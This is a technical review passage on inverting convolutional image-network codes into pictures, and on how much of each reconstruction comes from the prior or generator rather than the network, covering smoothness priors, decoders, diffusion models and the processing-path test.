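Jitter moves the image between steps to break up a grid that the network imposes on the derivatives. AlexNet's 11-pixel filters move four pixels at a time, so most pixels along a row fall under three filter positions, but every fourth pixel falls under only two and has less influence on the code. Olah and colleagues observed that each strided convolution or pooling layer adds a checkerboard pattern like this to the derivatives. They think it is an important source of the fine patterns in unregularised pictures, though they say they don't fully understand these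 patterns. With jitter, the grid lands on different pixels at each step, and much of its effect averages out. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter generally made pictures crisper, particularly in activation maximisation.

The size of the shift depends on the layer's stride, the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in its output. Mahendran and Vedaldi set T to about a quarter of the stride and draw shifts from 0 to T − 1 pixels. AlexNet's first layer has a stride of 4, so T is 1 and there is no jitter. From the third to the fifth convolutional layer the stride is 16, so the shifts range from 0 to 3 pixels and cover one full period of the first layer's grid. In the fully connected layers the shifts go up to 7 pixels.

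Jitter requires an image's code to match the target even when the image is shifted. The reference image itself usually fails this requirement, because shifting a photograph by three pixels changes its code in any layer that records position. For inversion, Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore switch jitter off at the end and run 50 more steps, which slightly lowers the reconstruction error.

### What smoothness costs at each layer

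The best measurements of how much the prior increases the error come from the 2014 paper. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the weight of the loss fixed and varied the weight of total variation, so a larger weight means a stronger prior, whereas a larger C means a weaker one. They inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 photographs at weights of 0.5, 5 and 50. The errors below are on the 2014 scale, where 100% is the average distance between the codes of two test photographs. The last column gives the weight they chose for each layer's pictures.

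| Layer | Error at 0.5 | Error at 5 | Error at 50 | Weight chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% | 0.5 |
| conv2 | 12.4% | 20.0% | 39.7% | 0.5 |
| conv3 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% | 5 |
| conv4 | 14.9% | 13.3% | 23.3% | 5 |
| conv5 | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% | 50 |
| fc6 | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 50 |
| fc7 | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 50 |
| fc8 | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 50 |

Raising the prior's weight from 0.5 to 50 multiplies the error by about four at conv1, by two at conv5 and by 1.6 at fc8. This makes sense if shallow codes record fine edges that deep codes mostly discard. Smoothing an image removes the detail that conv1's small filters measure, so conv1's code changes a lot, while the class scores at fc8 hardly change. This increase in error is therefore a rough measure of how much each layer depends on fine detail, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret a picture.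 The measure is rough because fc8 also has far fewer numbers to match.

In the middle of the table, the error at conv4 falls from 14.9% to 13.3% when the weight of the smoothness prior rises from 0.5 to 5, and the same happens at six of the 20 layers that Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted. This shouldn't happen if the search always finds the true minimum. If the stronger prior led to an image that was both smoother and a better match, that image would also have beaten the original winner under the weaker prior, and the search should have found it there. (Strictly, this applies to the loss plus the range penalty, but the penalty seems unlikely to explain the difference.) The search with the weaker prior probably stopped short of the best image. A smoothness prior can therefore help the search reach a pre-image, as well as select among pre-images.

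In the 2016 study, which used the new formulas, a strong prior again made inversions of early layers much less accurate but had little or no effect on the accuracy of inversions of deep layers.

### How strong a prior each layer received

In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi used these measurements to choose different values of C for different layers. VGG-M is a network similar to AlexNet, with more and smaller filters.

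| C | AlexNet and VGG-M | VGG-VD |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | up to relu3 | up to conv4_3 |
| 100 | conv4, relu4 | conv5_1 |
| 20 | conv5, relu5 | conv5_2, conv5_3 |
| 1 | all later layers | all later layers |

A rough calculation shows how differently inversion should behave at the two ends of this range. Mahendran and Vedaldi scaled the two penalties so that each is about 1 for a reasonable image, so the reference photograph has a loss of 0 and a total penalty of about 2. Reducing its contrast by 20% lowers the range penalty to 0.8⁶, or 0.26, and the total variation to 0.8², or 0.64, so the total penalty drops by about 1.1. At C = 1 this change lowers the objective unless the loss rises by more than 1.1, and even an image whose code is all zeros has a loss of only 1. At C = 300 the change lowers the objective only if the loss rises by less than 0.004. A pre-image made at C = 1 should therefore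 be paler or smoother than the photograph almost regardless of the code, while one made at C = 300 should not.

Mahendran and Vedaldi report that inversions of the convolutional layers get fuzzier with depth, and interpret this as a gradual loss of detail in the codes. But C falls from 300 to 20 over the same layers, so the stronger prior may cause some of the fuzziness. In AlexNet, comparisons are safest among the layers from conv1 to relu3, where C stays at 300.

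Mahendran and Vedaldi say that all the parameters except C can stay fixed across representations and types of visualisation. However, *Plug-In Inversion* (2022), which looks for images of a chosen class instead of matching a code, reports that the best weights for such penalties "vary wildly" with the architecture and the training set.

### Do the pre-images have the statistics of photographs?

Mahendran and Vedaldi also checked whether the prior made the pre-images statistically closer to photographs. They used the gradient magnitude, which measures how sharply brightness or colour changes at each pixel. In photographs it follows a characteristic, roughly exponential distribution, with many small changes and few large ones.

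Each of 100 photographs was compared with its AlexNet inversions by histogram intersection of their gradient magnitudes. This measure takes the smaller of the two histograms' values in each bin and adds these up, so identical histograms score 1 and histograms with no overlap score 0.

| Image | Nearly flat | Moderate change | Sharp change | Intersection with photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
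| Pre-image, prior too weak | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Pre-image, moderate prior | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Pre-image, prior too strong | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

In the second row, for example, the smaller values are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to 0.60.

In the real data, a weak prior worked best for shallow layers and a stronger one for intermediate layers. For the deepest layers, the prior's strength made little difference. The shallow result would make sense if those codes already contain most of the photograph's edges, since a strong prior could then only remove them. Deeper codes determine less of the fine detail, so the prior has to keep noise out of it.

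The test is partly circular, since total variation penalises the same gradients that the histogram counts. But the prior always pushes gradients down, while the test compares them with the photograph's, so the test can still detect an image that is too smooth, as in the last row of the table.

An image can score well and still look unnatural, because the histogram records how many sharp changes there are but not where they are. Turning a photograph upside down hardly changes its score, and neither does cutting it into large tiles and shuffling them, apart from the new edges at the seams. A picture with three spoonbill heads and no body could therefore score as well as one with an intact bird. This weakness shows in the deepest layers, where the statistic barely distinguished the prior strengths, yet the people in Mahendran and Vedaldi's preference study clearly favoured the strong prior.

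### How much of the picture comes from the prior?

Explainable Intelligent Systems objects that researchers adjust the objective, the prior and other settings until the pictures look intelligible to them. Pictures produced this way are poor evidence that the network itself is intelligible. The essay compares the practice to exploratory data analysis, which is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis but not to test one.

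The essay is about activation maximisation, but its description also fits the 2014 inversions. Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote that the prior's weight could be tuned using the reconstruction error, but they preferred to judge by the images because the method should produce visually meaningful ones. At conv5 they chose a weight that gave an error of 25.7%, although another gave 12.6%. The objection is weaker against inversion than against activation maximisation, though, because inversion has a target, so readers can check how much accuracy was lost to make the image legible.

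A smoothness prior can blur an edge, flatten a textured area or make one colour run into another, but it contains no information about what a fox looks like. If the picture shows a fox's eye in the right place, that detail must have come from the code. A detail's absence from the picture is weaker evidence about the code, because a blurred or empty area may mean either that the code contains nothing about that area or that the prior removed fine detail the code did contain.

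Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted only the central 5 × 5 positions of a layer's output and used the resulting blank areas to see how much of the image those positions depend on. The prior blanks out any part of the image that doesn't contribute to them. In some cases the remaining area was much smaller than the area connected to those positions in the network. This is useful, but the visible area ends where the code's influence becomes too weak to outweigh the prior, so the edge would probably move if C changed.

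Some inversions of deep layers, such as those from fc6 to fc8 in VGG-VD, contain large green regions. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that the green is probably a property of the networks, because the prior only encourages smoothness and treats all colour channels alike. This reasoning holds for the prior. Swapping the red and green channels of any image leaves both penalties unchanged, so the prior cannot favour green over red. The average colour, which the search treats as zero, does not explain the green either, since for ImageNet it is a brownish grey.

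But the prior can still affect how much green there is. It penalises large, even areas only lightly, so it may be responsible for the size and flatness of the regions, if not for their colour. It can also favour green indirectly. For example, if a unit's output is the greenness of a patch plus the strength of its texture, the search could reach the target value through either, and a prior that penalises texture pushes it towards green, even though the formula treats all colours alike. To rule this out, one would have to measure the amount of green at several values of C or under a different prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi report only that as they gradually removed the prior, random fine patterns took over and the images became harder to make out.

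### Changing the prior and keeping the code

Replacing the prior and inverting the same code again shows more directly what the prior contributes. Ulyanov and colleagues did this for AlexNet with a very different hand-designed prior. They fed fixed random noise into a second convolutional network, which output an image and was never trained on photographs. Instead of adjusting the pixels, the search adjusted this network's roughly two million weights, which started out random, until the output image had the target code.

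An untrained convolutional network has enough weights to produce almost any image, including static, so it isn't obvious why it should act as a prior. Ulyanov and colleagues tested this by fitting the network to four images: a photograph, the same photograph with noise added, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. It fitted the first two much faster than the others. The prior therefore lies in the order in which optimisation reaches images, and stopping early keeps most of the noise out.

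The new prior made the inversions much clearer than total variation did, especially at fc6 and fc7, where it often gave interpretable pictures and total variation still gave noisy ones. The comparison is by eye, without reconstruction errors, so we don't know whether the clearer pictures also match the codes better. It does show that the noise in the earlier fc7 pictures was not a property of the fc7 code. The added clarity may not be a property of the code either, since a convolutional generator tends to repeat similar textures across an image and can fill gaps with them. Ulyanov and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the 2016 study, call total variation a weak but "relatively unbiased" prior.

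Baust and colleagues measured the effect of changing the prior. Besides total variation, they tried smoothing only the change made at each step, and smoothing both the change and the whole image. They used 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, and inverted codes from a late layer in each of two convolutional networks, VGG19 and the much deeper DenseNet121. Each network then classified the pictures made from the other's codes. The table shows how often the top class was correct.

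| Prior | VGG19 codes, judged by DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 codes, judged by VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 44.0% | 5.9% |
| Smoothing each change | 43.5% | 4.5% |
| Smoothing each change and the image | 13.8% | 10.4% |

Baust and colleagues found that smoothing both gave the most natural-looking reconstructions from DenseNet121 and kept the class most often, but it did by far the worst for VGG19. They suggest that deeper networks produce more complex derivatives and so need heavier smoothing for the search to make progress. Since they don't report how closely the codes matched, a poor score could mean that the search failed or that the smoothing removed information the second network needed. Either way, the best of the three priors for DenseNet121 was the worst for VGG19, so a prior that works on AlexNet needs to be tested again on any other network.

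## Priors learned from photographs

A prior learned from photographs can add an eye to a reconstruction because the photographs contain eyes, which a smoothness penalty can't do. Pictures made with learned priors are therefore much easier to recognise, but they are weaker evidence about what the code contains. A fox's eye in the right place may mean that the code contains information about the eye, or it may mean that the code describes only an orange, furry head and the prior added the eye because such heads had eyes in the training photographs.

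In an extreme case, *Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) inverts a face classifier that outputs only 40 numbers, one for each attribute, such as high cheekbones or arched eyebrows. An image generator uses these numbers to produce a face of 256 × 256 pixels, or 196,608 values. The classifier gives the new face the same yes-or-no answer as the original for 92.3% of the attributes on average, so the outputs match fairly well. But 40 numbers cannot specify individual hairs or the folds of an ear, so nearly all the fine detail must come from the generator.

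### Patches from other photographs

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, wanted to correct the unnatural colours in Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions. They first showed that an image's code only weakly constrains its colours. Starting the search from a photograph with its colour channels shuffled, they made six garishly coloured images whose pool5 codes differed from the original photograph's by less than 1%.

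Their prior keeps a size penalty and a smoothness penalty and adds a third term,

$$R_{\text{patch}}(x)=\sum_p \lVert \tilde{x}_p-\tilde{d}_p\rVert^2$$

Here x̃_p is a small patch of the image and d̃_p is the most similar patch in a database of photographs, both normalised for brightness and contrast. The method involves no training. The database holds a million patches of 67 × 67 pixels, each stored with the 256 pool5 values computed at its position. To invert a code, the method retrieves patches with similar pool5 values. It then alternates between choosing the best patch for each part of the image and adjusting the pixels to fit both the patches and the code.

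Wei and colleagues measured error on 100 ImageNet photographs as the pixel distance between each inversion and its photograph, divided by the length of the photograph's pixel vector. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method had an error of 0.51 when it started from noise and 0.45 when it started from the retrieved patches. The patch prior reduced the error to 0.32. Most runs matched the code to within 1%, so the improvement is almost entirely in image properties that the code constrains weakly.

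The colours still depend partly on the code, because the code selects the patches. If the pool5 values for grass retrieve photographs of grass, the picture turns green, which is usually correct. It would also turn green if pool5 recorded the texture of grass but not its colour.

### Decoders and the average image

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced Mahendran and Vedaldi's search with a decoder, a network trained to turn codes back into images by minimising squared pixel error. They used ImageNet photographs to train a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. Inverting a new code then takes one pass through the decoder, with no optimisation. The pass takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for the search on a graphics processor.

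The results are blurry, and a two-pixel example shows why. Suppose a code records only the contrast between two pixels, |x₁ − x₂|, and half the training photographs with a contrast of 10 are (10, 0) and half are (0, 10). The decoder receives the same code for both, so it must produce the same output.

| Output | Squared error if the photograph is (10, 0) | Squared error if it is (0, 10) | Average | Code (target 10) |
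|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0 | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Training therefore favours (5, 5), a flat grey that matches neither photograph and has the wrong code. In general, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the photographs that share the code, weighted by how common they are:

$$\hat{x}(\Phi_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[x \mid \Phi(x)=\Phi_0\right]$$

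If (10, 0) were three times as common as (0, 10) in the training photographs, the best output would be (7.5, 2.5). The faint stripe in that output would come from the photographs, since the code does not record which pixel is brighter.

Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the blur as information because it increases with the number of different photographs that share a code. This is an advantage over sharper methods, since a blurred region at least shows that the detail is uncertain. But the average is blurry only where the photographs differ. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders to produce colour photographs from HOG and other codes computed on greyscale images, the sky, sea, grass and trees often came out in the right colours. People's clothes and skin sometimes stayed grey, and occasionally the decoder produced a wrong colour with no visible sign of uncertainty.

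On HOG, the decoder's pixel error was 0.24, where 1 is the average distance between two test photographs. HOGgles scored 0.61, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's search scored 0.63. This comparison favours the decoder, which was trained to minimise pixel error, just as comparing code errors favours the search. Pixel error is also a poor guide to how similar two images look. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) found that it often doesn't match people's judgements.

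In the 2015 paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions, then inverted the fc8 code of each. The decoder recovered the colours. Blue apples are not typical of the training photographs, so the prior alone is unlikely to have produced one. The colour must have come from the code, even though fc8 has only 1,000 numbers, one for each class. Most of the information was in the small values, because setting the five largest to zero made little difference to the picture.

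This seems to contradict the searches, which lost the colours and positions of objects in the deep layers. The garish images suggest an explanation. If changing the colours moves the code by less than 1%, the code may still record them, but faintly. A search that stops at an error of 10–20% can easily stop with the wrong colours, whereas a decoder can learn from over a million photographs how such small differences in the code relate to colour. Wrong colours in a picture made by search are therefore poor evidence that the layer has discarded colour.

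Researchers still use decoders of this kind. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* trains them on the codes of recent networks. A comparison in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) again found that their images were smooth and lacked fine detail.

### Generators that produce sharp images

A year later, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, kept the decoder but changed its training loss, which now had three parts:

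- the squared pixel difference, as before;
- the squared distance between the codes of the output and the photograph at a fixed comparison layer, usually AlexNet's pool5;
- a penalty from a discriminator, a network trained alongside the decoder to distinguish its outputs from real photographs.

The penalty falls when the discriminator classifies an output as a photograph, so the penalty acts as a learned natural-image prior. A decoder trained this way is usually called a generator.

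Removing parts of the loss showed what each contributes. Inversions of fc6 were blurry with the pixel term alone and noisy without the discriminator. With the pixel term and the discriminator but no comparison of codes, they were sharp but did not show the objects in the photograph. Any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry average satisfies that loss, even if it shows the wrong objects.

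The table gives errors in pixels and in code for AlexNet. For both, 100% is the average distance between two test photographs.

| Method | Error in | pool5 | fc6 | fc7 | fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with total variation | pixels | 71% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| | code | 19% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| 2015 decoder | pixels | 35% | 51% | 56% | 58% |
| 2016 generator, pixel term only | pixels | – | 46% | – | – |
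| | code | – | 79% | – | – |
| 2016 generator, full loss | pixels | 43% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| | code | 37% | 48% | 45% | 29% |

The two errors rank the methods in almost opposite orders. At fc6, training on pixels alone gives the lowest pixel error in the table, 46%, but its code error is 79%, not much better than a random photograph's. As in the two-pixel example, an average of pre-images need not be a pre-image. The search has the lowest code error and the highest pixel error. The full generator falls between these two methods on both errors. Its pictures look by far the most natural, although its code error at fc6 is two and a half times that of the search.

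Dosovitskiy and Brox also fed each generated picture back through AlexNet and the generator, up to 20 times. The pictures changed little over several rounds, while those from a decoder trained only on pixels quickly drifted from the photograph. This suggests the generator preserves the parts of the code it uses. Stability doesn't show where a detail first came from, because a generator that drew the same eye on every orange, furry head would also give stable pictures.

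They concluded that even AlexNet's class probabilities contain "rich texture, color, and position information". The apple example supports the claim about colour. The evidence for texture is weaker, because the discriminator penalises any output without realistic texture, whatever the code contains.

### Diffusion models with the code as an input

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from photographs. It starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until it reaches a realistic image. Different starting noise gives a different image. The 2016 generator could produce only one picture per code, because the training data had one photograph for each code and the loss did not reward variety.

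Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained a diffusion model called RCDM to predict the noise in a noisy photograph, given that photograph and the code of the clean one. Most of the codes came from versions of ResNet50 trained on unlabelled photographs. Each of these was a list of 2,048 values, averaged over all positions in the image.

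Bordes and colleagues checked the match by computing the code of each generated image and ranking photographs by how close their codes were to it. The photograph that supplied the target code almost always came first, with an average rank of 1.00 for one network and 1.01 for another.

FeatInv, the method of Neukirch and colleagues, freezes MiniSD, a ready-made diffusion model that generates images from text, and trains an attachment (a ControlNet) that feeds the code into it. Training took two to three days on two graphics processors for each network. The codes of the resulting images matched the original codes only loosely, with a median cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.61.

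Neukirch and colleagues scored realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses codes from a standard network to compare the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of photographs. Lower values are better. FID doesn't compare any generated image with its own reference image. Neukirch and colleagues also tested MiniSD with only the class name in its prompt and no code.

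| Network | FID with code | Same top class with code | Correct top class from class name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 12.3 | 63% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.1 | 76% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 11.6 | 81% | 72% |

The last two columns measure slightly different things, because the first uses the network's own label for the photograph and the second uses the class in the prompt. Even so, for ResNet50, a generator given only a word or phrase about the class did as well as one given the whole code. Keeping the class is therefore very weak evidence that a picture reproduces anything else in the code.

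FID is no better as a test of the code. Neukirch and colleagues repeated the experiment with codes averaged over all positions. The median cosine similarity fell to between 0.09 and 0.18, and the top class stayed the same only about one time in five. Yet the FID was between 26 and 36, which they call acceptable and which is close to the 29 they give for a diffusion model prompted with the class. The averaged codes gave natural-looking images only when the text prompt had a strong influence, so the realism came largely from the generator and its prompt.

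### Guiding a diffusion model towards the code

Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, go back to searching for a match. They use Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, with an empty prompt and no further training. At each step, the method estimates the finished image, computes its code with the network under study, and measures the squared distance to the target. It then uses the derivative of this distance to adjust the noise that the model removes next. Apart from scaling, the loss is the same as in Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, but the diffusion model makes the image more realistic between updates.

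The method makes about 13,000 such updates over 1,000 steps. It makes 5,000 of them in the first five steps, which largely settle the layout. One image takes about two and a half hours. Shirahama and colleagues inverted the codes of 200 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The codes came from a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 and from the layer before the output of an ordinary ResNet-50. For comparison, they searched both collections for the real photograph whose code was nearest to each target. The table shows average squared distances to the target code.

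| Network | Generated image, closest | Generated image, final | Nearest other photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.076 | 0.25 | 1.27 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.6 | 24.4 | 70.7 |

"Closest" is the image that matched best at any point in the process, which is the one they report. Codes of photographs in this version of CLIP have an average length of about 2.08, so a squared distance of 0.076 is an error of roughly 2% by the 2016 formula. That is much lower than the 10–20% Mahendran and Vedaldi reported for AlexNet, although the networks differ. All 200 images for CLIP, and all but five for ResNet-50, were closer to their targets than any other photograph in the collection.

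RCDM's average squared distance on the same ResNet-50 codes was 277, about four times that of the nearest photograph. This seems inconsistent with its near-perfect ranks, but both can be true. Suppose that the target code is (0, 0), another photograph has the code (8, 0), and the generated image has the code (0, 16). The generated image is 16 from the target and 17.9 from the other photograph, so the target ranks first. Yet the generated image is twice as far from the target as the other photograph is. Codes with thousands of values leave plenty of room for this, so a rank of 1 does not guarantee a close match. (Bordes and colleagues computed their ranks on other versions of ResNet50, so the two results are not directly comparable.)

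Three graduate students scored the pictures for likeness to the photograph, from 1 (unrecognisable) to 4 (acceptable). On MS-COCO photographs, the guided method averaged 2.22 and RCDM 1.86. On ImageNet, the source of RCDM's training photographs, both averaged 2.40, even though RCDM's codes were much further from their targets. Training a generator on similar photographs can evidently compensate for a poor code match.

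One picture closely matched CLIP's code for an image of a wolf but had a badly assembled body. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP may be largely insensitive to anatomy. This inference is fairly safe whatever the prior, because the codes of the two images are so close. To judge how close they are, though, one would need to know how far the code moves when somebody rearranges the legs in a real photograph of a wolf. The researchers also suggest that ResNet-50's codes may have more imperfections than CLIP's, because more of its pictures were unrecognisable. This is less convincing, since the guidance may work better with CLIP.

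### Does a detail come from the network or the generator?

*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) gives a useful criterion for any reconstructed image. The evidence supports a detail if it remains under a different prior and changes predictably with the measurement, which in inversion is the code.

The red, green and blue apples are a test of this sort, with the decoder fixed and the code changed. Similarly, Neukirch and colleagues weaken one component of ConvNeXt's code to a quarter of its strength and regenerate the picture from the same starting noise, so any change in the picture must be due to the code. However, the altered code may not correspond to any real photograph, and they note that a way to detect such codes is still needed.

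One can also keep the generator fixed and change the network. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) did this for activation maximisation in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. They searched for an input to one of the 2016 generators that gave an image exciting a chosen unit. The images looked almost real, so they asked whether the structure, colour and sharpness came from the unit or the generator. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. The altered images were cut into quarters and rearranged for the first network, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator throughout, units for ordinary classes gave ordinary pictures, while units for altered classes gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail.

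This is strong evidence that the generator did not impose those three properties. The evidence is weaker for finer details, such as the shape of an eye, because none of the alterations targeted them. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the pictures got worse as the network's architecture became less like that of AlexNet, whose codes the generator had learned to invert. If one network produces clearer pictures than another, the reason may therefore only be that the generator suits that network better.

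Diffusion models make it easy to draw several samples from one code. Bordes and colleagues treat features that the samples share as present in the code and features that vary as absent, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi did with repeated searches. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) applies the same rule. But samples can also share a feature because it is common in photographs. A diffusion model trained on HOG codes would probably colour every lawn green, and applying the rule would then lead to the wrong conclusion that HOG records colour. A feature can also vary even though the code records it, if the samples match the code poorly, as with the spoonbill's legs.

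*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) looks for details that no decoder could recover. It pastes a detail from one image into another, choosing cases where the measurements hardly change. A decoder then gives nearly the same output with and without the detail, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. The same procedure could test a network's code without relying on how any generator fills in missing details.

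Another test is to invert images unlike the training photographs, since the generator's learned prior is more likely to be wrong for them. FeatInv, trained on ImageNet, kept the content of images from an art collection but changed their style more than that of ordinary photographs. Either the generator replaced the style or ConvNeXt's code did not contain it. When given an unfamiliar image, RCDM reproduced some of its characteristics. Both results come from visual inspection of examples.

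The most demanding control uses a code that belongs to no photograph. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, recommends a control with no signal, because a strong generator can produce a fluent, typical picture of a class from almost no information. Dosovitskiy and Brox did something similar in 2015, when they drew each value of a code independently at random. Their decoders for the fully connected layers still produced somewhat realistic images, and a viewer could not tell from the images alone that the code was meaningless.

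Measuring the output's code can give that warning. CLIP also computes codes for captions, and Shirahama and colleagues rescaled these to the typical length of a photograph's code and used them as targets. The squared distance between the output's code and the target stayed at about 2.5, over 30 times the value for real photographs, and the objects in the pictures were barely recognisable. They conclude that probably no real images have codes near those targets.

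| Method | Code of the output checked | Several samples per code | Same generator, altered network | Unfamiliar images or codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch database | yes, mostly within 1% | not reported | no | not reported |
| 2015 decoder | only in the 2016 paper | impossible | no, but altered photographs | recoloured apple, random codes |
| 2016 generator | yes | no | only for activation maximisation | mixtures of two codes |
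| RCDM | by rank | yes, judged by eye | no, retrained for each network | yes, judged by eye |
| FeatInv | yes | variation not measured | no, retrained for each network | yes, judged by eye |
| Guided diffusion | yes, against nearest photograph | two runs, only distances compared | several networks, none altered | caption codes |

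## Does the network process synthetic images as it processes photographs?

A synthetic image can produce the right code, or excite the right unit, through activity in earlier layers that is very different from the activity photographs produce. Suppose a late unit responds to photographs of cats because earlier units respond to fur and paws. A search might find an image that excites the late unit through earlier units that cat photographs hardly affect. That image would be poor evidence of how the network recognises cats, even if it looked very much like a cat. One can check for this by running the synthetic image and some photographs through the network and comparing their activations layer by layer.

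### The processing-path test

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proposed this check for activation maximisation in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used the method of Olah and colleagues to make images for units in the last layer of Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each unit in that layer represents one class, so it is clear which photographs to compare its images with.

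At each layer, the test computes the Spearman correlation between the activations of two images. To put the result on a meaningful scale, Geirhos and colleagues used two baselines, the average correlation between photographs of the same class and the average between photographs of different classes:

$$s=\frac{\rho_{\text{synthetic}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}$$

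Here ρ_synthetic is the average correlation between the synthetic images for a class and photographs of that class. For example, if cat photographs correlate at 0.50 with each other and at 0.40 with photographs of other classes, synthetic cats that correlate at 0.42 with cat photographs score 0.2. A score of 1 means that the synthetic images correlate with photographs of their class as strongly as those photographs correlate with each other, and a score of 0 means that they correlate no more strongly than photographs of other classes do.

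Geirhos and colleagues tested ten random classes, with ten synthetic images each, on 138 layers and sub-layers. They left out photographs that the network misclassified. The largest layer has 802,816 values, and they estimated that a full comparison would take about 1,800 years, so they used a sample of the pairs.

The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity gave the same result.

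The low scores in the earliest layers are weak evidence. A convolutional layer has a separate value for each position, so a cat on the left and a cat on the right produce quite different activations even if both excite the same filters. Photographs of the same class are therefore barely more alike than unrelated ones, and a small difference in correlation can move the score from 1 to 0. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01, and they acknowledge that a useful synthetic image may differ from photographs in its low-level features. The middle layers matter more because their units respond to parts of objects, and the scores were low in many of those layers too.

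The search maximised a unit in the last layer, so some similarity just below that unit is expected. The higher scores near the end therefore do not show that the network processes the images normally either.

The synthetic images are unlike anything in the training set, but ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain why they failed. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for networks, and NINCO, which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, the network processed two NINCO photographs of the same class much more similarly than a synthetic image and a photograph of its class. However, the synthetic images may be much further from the training photographs than NINCO is.

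### Synthetic images with more natural paths

In the workshop paper *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) claim to have made synthetic images with natural activation paths. Like the older method, theirs maximises a class score, but it adjusts the pixels directly rather than the image's frequency components. It also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and randomly rescales, rotates and shifts the image during the search.

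They tested these "prototypes" on ResNet-18 and InceptionV1, using 11 random ImageNet classes and 100 photographs of each. The original comparison was between pairs of images, but they averaged the activations of each class's 100 photographs and measured how close each prototype and each photograph came to that average. They used Spearman correlation and L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences.

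| | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation, prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Mean correlation, photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean correlation, photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Layers where prototypes did better on correlation | 38 of 67 | 147 of 224 |
| Layers where prototypes did better on distance | 55 of 67 | 150 of 223 |

Putting these mean correlations into the formula above gives scores of about 1.4 and 1.6, so by this measure the prototypes look more natural than photographs. But the measure favours images whose activations are close to the class average. Suppose half the photographs of a class give two units the activations (10, 0) and the other half (0, 10). The average is (5, 5), and an image with those activations would score better than every photograph, although no photograph of the class produces them.

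A direct comparison with the older method is more convincing. Tagade and Rumbelow give the mean correlation for three classes on ResNet-18.

| Class | Older method | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito net | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Flute | 0.31 | 0.54 |

A preference for average images may inflate the values in the second column, but the gap is large. This suggests that the failure Geirhos and colleagues found depends heavily on how the search works and is not inevitable for synthetic images.

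Tagade and Rumbelow blame the use of frequency components, but they changed several things at once, so it isn't clear which change helped. They also chose the random transformations by trying 125 combinations on the goldfish class and keeping the one with the highest path similarity. This means they tuned the method to the same measure they used to evaluate it, though this doesn't invalidate the result, because goldfish was not among the 11 test classes.

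Tagade and Rumbelow also made two predictions from the prototypes. The prototype for "academic gown" contained a light-skinned face, so they predicted that ResNet-18 would recognise gowns less often on darker-skinned people. With about 50 photographs in each group, accuracy was 60% for darker-skinned people and 72.5% for lighter-skinned people, a gap that could easily arise by chance in samples this small. They also predicted that a face in a photograph of a mortarboard would make the network more likely to answer "academic gown". Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one. They did not try this with the older images, so we can't tell whether the more natural paths made the predictions possible.

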